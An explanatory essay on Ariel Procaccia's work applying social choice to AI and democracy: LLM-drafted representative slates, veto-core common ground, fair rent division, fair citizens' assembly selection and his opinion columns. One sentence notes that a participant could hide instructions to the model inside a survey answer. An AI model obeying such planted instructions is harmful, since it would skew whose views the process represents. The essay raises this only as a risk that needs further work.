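The new guarantee weakens gradually as the answers get worse. Suppose every predicted rating is within β points of the truth. Suppose also that the generative query finds a statement with at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement has, though its supporters may be up to δ points less satisfied. The best statement is chosen only from those up to μ times the permitted length, because GPT-4o tended to write less than it was allowed. A group then needs to be 1/(γμ) times its normal size to have a claim, and the level it can claim falls by 2β + δ points. If β is 1, γ is 0.8, δ is 0 and μ is 1, the group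 must be 25% larger and may lose two points. No algorithm can avoid the loss of 2β + δ, and the increase in group size is close to the smallest possible.

This result improves on a proof that assumes no errors, but the guarantee can still be weak. β must be at least as large as the worst prediction error, and in the abortion study even the average error was 0.93 on a seven-point scale. With predictions that inaccurate, a group could lose about two points or more. The worst case may be rare, though, and in simulations with random errors the violations were much smaller than the bound permits.

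Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with four alternatives. One was a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length. Another clustered similar texts and wrote a statement for each cluster. The last two asked GPT-4o for a slate in a single prompt, with or without the people's texts. The table gives the average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 6 and, in brackets, the share of 100 test statements that a large enough group could have claimed under the guarantee. A lower share is better.

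| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements, no word limit | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with people's texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
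| Single prompt without them | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE came first in every comparison, although two of its leads in satisfaction on the obesity data were not statistically significant. A larger problem is that no human rated any of these slates. Boehmer and colleagues could not ask the reviewers for ratings, so they had GPT-4o predict them, using a different and more expensive prompt from the one inside PROSE. The two sets of predictions had a fairly low correlation, which makes the test more independent but also means that at least one of them predicts people's ratings badly. The abortion study is smaller and older, but it is still the better evidence that real people feel represented by a slate.

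### Similar words, opposite views

PROSE finds like-minded people partly with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, show that standard embeddings are a poor guide to who agrees with whom. For example, one participant wrote that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. A widely used type of embedding placed this statement closer to the same sentence with its meaning reversed than to a paraphrase.

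Blair and colleagues built 875 such tests from real participants' opinions. The best of four standard embeddings chose the paraphrase over the reversal 48.3% of the time, about chance, and the worst did so 6.3% of the time. Retraining the best one on artificial examples of the same kind raised its score to 80.0%. On real votes and ratings from 11 online consultations, its accuracy at predicting which of two statements a person prefers rose much less, from 65.2% to 68.6%, since people who agree often use similar words anyway. Learning from votes on the topic itself worked better, reaching 77.6%.

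### One statement for everyone

A slate can represent people who disagree without bringing them closer together. The Habermas Machine, the drafting system whose data Nasipuri and colleagues used, searches for a single statement that a group can share. It chooses among its drafts with Schulze's rule, under which a draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), including Procaccia, argue that a majority rule is unsuitable for finding common ground. For example, if a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins if 51% of the group slightly prefer it.

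They instead propose the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. In general, a coalition with a share t of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer alternatives that make up more than 1 − t + ε of what the model would write, where ε is a small tolerance. In the example, any minority of more than about 1% could block the insult.

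To find a statement that no coalition can block, the algorithm draws a large number of statements from the model. It then picks people at random, one at a time, and each strikes out the remaining statement they like least, until one statement is left. The number of statements and people needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, and does not depend on the size of the population. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Even so, for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements, so the first people would have to pick their least favorite from thousands. Chooi and colleagues tested smaller samples, using ChatGPT to generate both the statements and the preferences of invented people. The algorithm found statements that were hard to block, while Schulze's rule sometimes chose ones that were easy to block. Asking a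 language model directly for a common-ground statement also worked well, but much less well when the model was poorly matched to the population.

A minority will struggle to veto anything if the model rarely writes the statements that the minority prefers. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people could accept the result only if they found the model's range of statements broadly acceptable.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which Procaccia co-wrote, describes repeated rounds of online dialogue among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Language models helped to draft statements, and a ranking method favoured those with support on both sides. The process ended with joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with.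 Such agreement is striking during a war, but the participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of what the Israeli and Palestinian publics would accept.

### Predictions in place of participation

Lazar and Manuali (2024) make the most direct criticism in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, which discusses *Generative Social Choice* by name. They think democracy is valuable partly because citizens take part in it and change their minds when they meet people who disagree. A process that surveys people once and then predicts their views treats those views as fixed. More rounds of questions would let people update their answers, but would not replace meeting people who disagree.

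This objection is right about any plan to replace deliberation with predictions, but it is weaker against using predictions to prepare for deliberation. A slate could show the members of a citizens' assembly what the wider public thinks before they start talking, and Blair and colleagues suggest using their embeddings to put people with different views in the same discussion group. The peacebuilders' process also had several rounds, and its participants judged the final statements themselves.

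Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics lacks options, and suspect that generated statements win support by being vague. The abortion study gives some support to that suspicion, since its middle statement lists cases in which abortion should be legal but doesn't say whether it should be legal otherwise. But participants rated how completely a statement captured their view, and a vague statement should do badly on that question. Lazar and Manuali are less fair when they say that 16% of people saw a significant divergence between the statements and the opinions behind them. Those raters had not supplied the opinions, and 15 of the 16 still said that their statement captured their view "well" or "very well".

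Their argument about losing is harder to answer. People who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the result because they can see how the votes produced it. If a language model helped to produce the result, nobody can fully inspect how, and running the model again may give a different answer. Fish and colleagues reply with a rule they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the slate stands only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the guarantee. Otherwise the organisers can fall back on a slate that meets the guarantee for the statements people voted on. This gives people the final check, but it also brings back much of the work that the model was meant to save. The rule also can't detect violations involving statements that no participant thought to write.

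The guarantees also don't cover several kinds of error. The tests measured the average accuracy of the predictions, so the model could be less accurate for some groups, which would then be represented less well. The model may also favour certain political views when it writes. A participant could hide instructions to the model in a survey answer. Fish and colleagues say these problems need work before anyone uses the process where the stakes are high.

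The two sides disagree less about binding decisions than the criticism suggests. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but welcome them in informal public debate. Boehmer and colleagues write that their work should at most inform decisions, and Blair and colleagues warn against basing binding decisions on their embeddings. Fish and colleagues go further. They describe their process as a voting rule and expect that, with verification, it could one day be used in high-stakes settings.

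## What has he built for fair decisions, and what does he say publicly about AI?

Generative social choice is still in trials, but people have used some of Procaccia's other tools for real decisions for years. He builds them by starting from a precise definition of fairness, as he described in the Harvard interview of December 2025.

### Rent and household goods

Procaccia and colleagues launched Spliddit, a not-for-profit website, in 2014. People use it to divide rent, taxi fares, artwork and Halloween candy, according to Harvard SEAS's *Ariel Procaccia Named a Harvard College Professor*. For rent, the fairness condition is envy-freeness, which means nobody would rather have a roommate's room at the roommate's price.

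Suppose Ana and Ben rent a two-room flat for $2,000 a month. Each of them splits the $2,000 between the rooms according to what they think the rooms are worth. Ana puts $1,300 on the large room and $700 on the small one, and Ben puts $1,100 and $900. If Ana takes the large room at a price p, Ben pays 2,000 − p for the small one, and neither envies the other if

Ana: 1,300 − p ≥ 700 − (2,000 − p), which means p ≤ 1,300
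Ben: 900 − (2,000 − p) ≥ 1,100 − p, which means p ≥ 1,100

Any price from $1,100 to $1,300 works. If Ben took the large room instead, he would envy Ana at any price above $1,100 and she would envy him at any price below $1,300, so no price would work. An envy-free division always assigns the rooms in the way that gives the highest total value, here $2,200 rather than $1,800.

That still leaves a $200 range of possible prices. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, including Procaccia, 2017) recommends the envy-free prices that make the worst-off roommate as well off as possible. In the example, the large room then costs $1,200, and each roommate pays $100 less than they think their room is worth. Spliddit adopted this rule, and users the researchers surveyed found it fairer than an arbitrary envy-free division.

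The guarantee applies only to the values people report. If Ben knew Ana's numbers, he could claim to value the large room at $1,290 and the small one at $710. That would raise the large room's price to $1,295 and lower Ben's rent from $800 to $705.

Items are harder to divide fairly when people can't split them or pay each other for them. Suppose Carla and Dan inherit a painting, a clock and a vase, and each has 100 points to spread over them. Carla gives the painting 60, the clock 30 and the vase 10, while Dan gives them 70, 20 and 10. Whoever doesn't get the painting will envy the other, so no division is envy-free. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2019), Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, again including Procaccia, study a rule that picks the division with the highest product of everyone's point totals. Under this rule, Dan gets the painting and Carla gets the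 clock and vase, for a product of 70 × 40 = 2,800.

The rule guarantees two things, provided that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values and that some division gives everyone something they value. First, no other division is better for someone and worse for no one, since such a division would have a higher product. Second, if one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Carla envies Dan, for example, but she wouldn't if the painting were removed from his bundle.

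The second guarantee takes a little algebra. Suppose a person values her own bundle at a and somebody else's at b. The other bundle must contain an item, worth g > 0 to her, that makes up at most a fraction g/b of its owner's total. (If every item she values made up more than that, the fractions would add up to more than 1.) Moving that item to her multiplies the product by at least

(1 + g/a)(1 − g/b) = 1 + g(b − a − g)/(ab).

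If she would still envy the owner with the item removed, then b − g > a and this factor is above 1, so the division could not have had the highest product.

### Seats on a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public question and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite many people at random and fill the panel from those who volunteer. Volunteers are not typical of the public, so organisers set quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. They then have to balance two aims that Procaccia describes in the Harvard SEAS interview: the assembly should reflect the population, and everyone should have a real chance of selection.

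Quotas make equal chances impossible when one group volunteers more than another. If 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten needs exactly five graduates, each graduate has about a 6% chance of being picked and everyone else has a 25% chance. No algorithm can change that, but when several quotas overlap, the organisers' method of drawing the panel can make the chances more unequal than they need to be.

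For example, a panel of two needs a man and a woman, one of them young and the other older. The volunteers are one young man, three older men, three young women and three older women. The young man can only serve with an older woman, which gives three possible panels, and an older man can only serve with a young woman, which gives nine.

| Volunteers | Chance for each if all 12 panels are equally likely | Chance for each if the lowest chance is as high as possible |
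|---|---|---|
| 1 young man | 25% | 50% |
| 3 older women | 8% | 17% |
| 3 older men | 25% | 17% |
| 3 young women | 25% | 17% |

The algorithm in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, including Procaccia, *Nature*, 2021) produces the last column. It assigns a probability to each whole panel that meets the quotas, chosen to make the lowest of any person's chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In the example, that amounts to tossing a coin to choose between the two kinds of panel and then drawing the members at random.

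A real pool of volunteers allows far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the best probabilities for choosing among them. It then searches for another panel that would raise the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected. It repeats these steps until no such panel exists.

Before this, organisers commonly filled the seats one at a time, starting with the quotas that looked hardest to fill, and nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on data from ten assemblies and found that their algorithm gave substantially fairer chances. The older method left some volunteers in several assemblies with almost no chance. Organisers had used the new algorithm for more than 40 assemblies when the paper came out, and Procaccia and his co-authors also offer it through a website, Panelot.

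In the small example, an older man can raise his chance of selection from 17% to 25% by pretending to be young, because the algorithm gives people with rare combinations of traits a higher chance. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, including Procaccia, 2024) proves that such lying can be a serious problem and proposes alternatives that offer less to gain from it as the pool grows. There is also no method of drawing the panel that can correct for a trait without a quota. If people who distrust politicians rarely volunteer, an assembly that meets its quotas for age and education exactly will still have too few of them.

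### Virtual democracy

Procaccia's work on alignment grew out of an idea he calls virtual democracy, in which models of people vote on their behalf. In his lecture slides *Social Choice and AI* (2026), he divides it into three steps: collect people's judgments on example cases, use those judgments to learn a model of each person's preferences, and have the models vote on each new case.

The first system was for self-driving cars. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used judgments from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They modeled each visitor's preferences, but a car can't run more than a million models in an emergency, so they averaged the models into one in advance. This made decisions fast but reduced the public to a single average voter,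 much as a single reward model does in RLHF. The visitors had chosen to take part, so their average may not match that of any country's population. The system remained a research prototype.

The second system had far fewer voters and a more practical purpose. It was designed to recommend which charity should receive each donation of surplus food collected by 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), which Procaccia co-authored, describes how the team built it. Procaccia's slides list the participants as three employees, six donors, eight people from recipient organisations and six volunteers.

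Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time and local poverty. The researchers then fitted a list of weights β to each person's answers. They assumed that the person's utility for an option x is β·x plus normally distributed noise with a variance of ½. The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

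where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 means an 84% chance. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve in place of Φ, but there is a separate β for each person, and the noise stands only for that person's inconsistency. Disagreement between people remains visible until the vote.

The vote uses Borda count. In RLHF the Borda ranking is a by-product of the fitting, but here the researchers chose it because predicted votes contain mistakes and the winner should not depend on them. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, including Procaccia, 2019) analyses this problem. It assumes that the chance of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs the ranking puts in the wrong order and φ is at most 1. If φ is 0.5, each extra reversed pair halves the chance, and with three options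 the prediction is exactly right 38% of the time.

They prove that if two options have sufficiently different Borda scores under people's true preferences, the predicted votes are unlikely to reverse their order. Each person's errors affect the scores only slightly, and many of the errors cancel out. Rules that always follow a consistent set of majority preferences lack this robustness, because prediction errors can flip one narrow majority and change the result.

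That result is in tension with the 2024 work on axioms, in which Procaccia and his co-authors proposed a rule for RLHF that follows consistent majorities. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the 2024 paper assumes that the developer knows the majorities. In practice, a developer would have to estimate them, and the earlier paper showed that such rules are fragile when majorities are estimated.

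Lee and colleagues tested the food system on past donations and compared its choices with the staff's, measuring how widely the food was shared and how far it had to travel. They concluded that letting participants design the algorithm had improved how donations were distributed. One participant thought the result "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". People who helped to build a system may well judge it kindly, and with only 23 participants, the choice of who took part matters a great deal. The researchers designed the system to support the organisation's staff, who could still make their own decisions.

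### Newspaper columns

Procaccia wrote most of his columns about AI at Carnegie Mellon University, before he moved to Harvard in 2020. His first for Bloomberg Opinion, *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You*, appeared on 7 January 2019. In a post on his own website titled *Bloomberg Opinion*, Procaccia (2019) called the column's subject a "tragedy of the commons" in AI research, meaning that everyone gains by taking more of a shared resource until too little is left. In *The New York Times* that September, Metz (2019) quoted him asking, if companies keep hiring the leading scholars, "who will train the next generation of innovators in artificial intelligence?"

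Metz also reported some evidence for the worry, a study which found that when significantly more professors left a university, the number of AI entrepreneurs among its students fell by 13%. A Google spokesman replied that many professors who joined the company later returned to their universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) finds that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. It also finds that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. In 2026, Procaccia himself combines his Harvard chair with a visiting post at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which his Foresight Institute biography lists.

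In his second column, *AI Researchers Are Pushing Bias Out of Algorithms*, published on 7 March, Procaccia (2019) defended his field. He accepted that critics had raised serious examples of bias, in areas such as bail and facial recognition, but thought they overlooked how much researchers were doing about it. Two new conferences on ethical AI had received more than 400 papers between them that year, and two of the five prize-winning papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 were about fairness. He described the task in the same two steps as his own work, and called the dozens of competing definitions of fairness "an embarrassment of riches".

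Those figures show that researchers cared about bias, but they don't show that the systems in use had become fairer. Having dozens of definitions also has a drawback, because some of the common ones can't all hold at once. Choosing between them is the sort of collective decision he takes seriously in his later work on alignment.

Procaccia acknowledged that the research would be futile, "barring massive regulation", if the big technology companies wanted to keep things as they were. He was optimistic about the companies, mainly because the experts who shape their AI come from the same community as academic researchers and share its principles. He mentioned regulation only in passing and did not argue for or against it.

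In the same column, after listing autonomous weapons, the future of work and the possible advantage to repressive regimes, Procaccia wrote that a superintelligent system without humanity's best interests at heart "is becoming a credible possibility". He believed the AI community could meet the challenge, but his only argument was its members' commitment to the good of humanity. He wrote this in March 2019, well before chatbots came into wide use, so it may not be his view now. He took no position on slowing AI development in the column, and did not discuss the question in the December 2025 interview.

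In *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts*, published on 10 July, Procaccia (2019) discussed what the term "AI" means. McDonald's had bought Dynamic Yield, a company known for its AI, for $300 million, and a former employee wrote that its product had nothing to do with AI. Procaccia thought the critic was confusing two problems. Some companies mislead people on purpose, but the term has also been broad since researchers founded the field in 1956. His example was A*, a search algorithm from the 1960s that finds routes and solves puzzles. It chooses its next step by adding two numbers, which hardly looks intelligent, yet it is one of the field's basic tools. He admitted in a footnote that calculating one of those numbers can be arbitrarily complicated. He advised investors and journalists to ask how a company's technology fits into the wider field rather than draw conclusions from the label.

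In March 2020 he wrote *It's Time for AI to Outgrow Gaming* for *The Washington Post*. In *Op-ed about AI and games in the Washington Post*, Procaccia (2020) summarized his argument that researchers should apply AI's success in recreational games to real-world strategic situations.

### Democracy and measurement

Procaccia has also written columns that apply the same reasoning outside AI. His publication list includes *Lotteries Instead of Elections? Not So Arbitrary* (September 2019) and *Let's Raffle Off Congressional Seats* (May 2021). Their titles suggest using random selection to choose legislators as well as advisory panels.

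On 11 February 2026 *The New York Times* published Procaccia's piece on global university rankings, which put China's universities on top. In *Op-ed about university rankings in The New York Times*, Procaccia (2026) called this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward models in RLHF are open to the same problem. *SEAS Dean's Dialogue* (Harvard FAS, 2026) listed him as a speaker on an alignment panel at Harvard a week earlier, with Boaz Barak, Smitha Milli and others, on the tensions between safety, personalisation and pluralism.

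In the December 2025 interview with Harvard SEAS, Procaccia was most concerned with the state of democracy. He said that trust in institutions is low and polarisation is high, while the way people make collective decisions has changed little in centuries. He wants to use mathematics and computer science that did not exist when people designed today's institutions.

His largest current project is an online platform for public debate, where people deliberate in groups. In April 2026, Harvard SEAS's *Using AI to Banish the Echo Chamber* reported that the Laude Institute, a non-profit research organisation, had given his team a seed grant for the platform. The team can compete for a further $10 million and hopes eventually to involve at least 0.5% of the US population, about 1.7 million people. Some views are usually overrepresented when anyone can join a discussion, and Procaccia said AI would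 help to form groups "that are always balanced in terms of viewpoints".

This plan avoids part of Lazar and Manuali's objection to generative social choice, because people would talk to one another and AI would only arrange and support the conversation. But balancing the groups doesn't make the participants as a whole representative. A platform open to everyone will attract people who like political discussion, and if few supporters of a view join, there won't be enough of them to balance every group.

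Procaccia ended his spring 2026 lecture on social choice and AI with a slide headed "In AI we trust?" On it, he told students that generative AI offers new building blocks for democratic systems. He warned that people can misuse the technology to subvert democratic processes, but said it can revitalise democracy if they use it responsibly.
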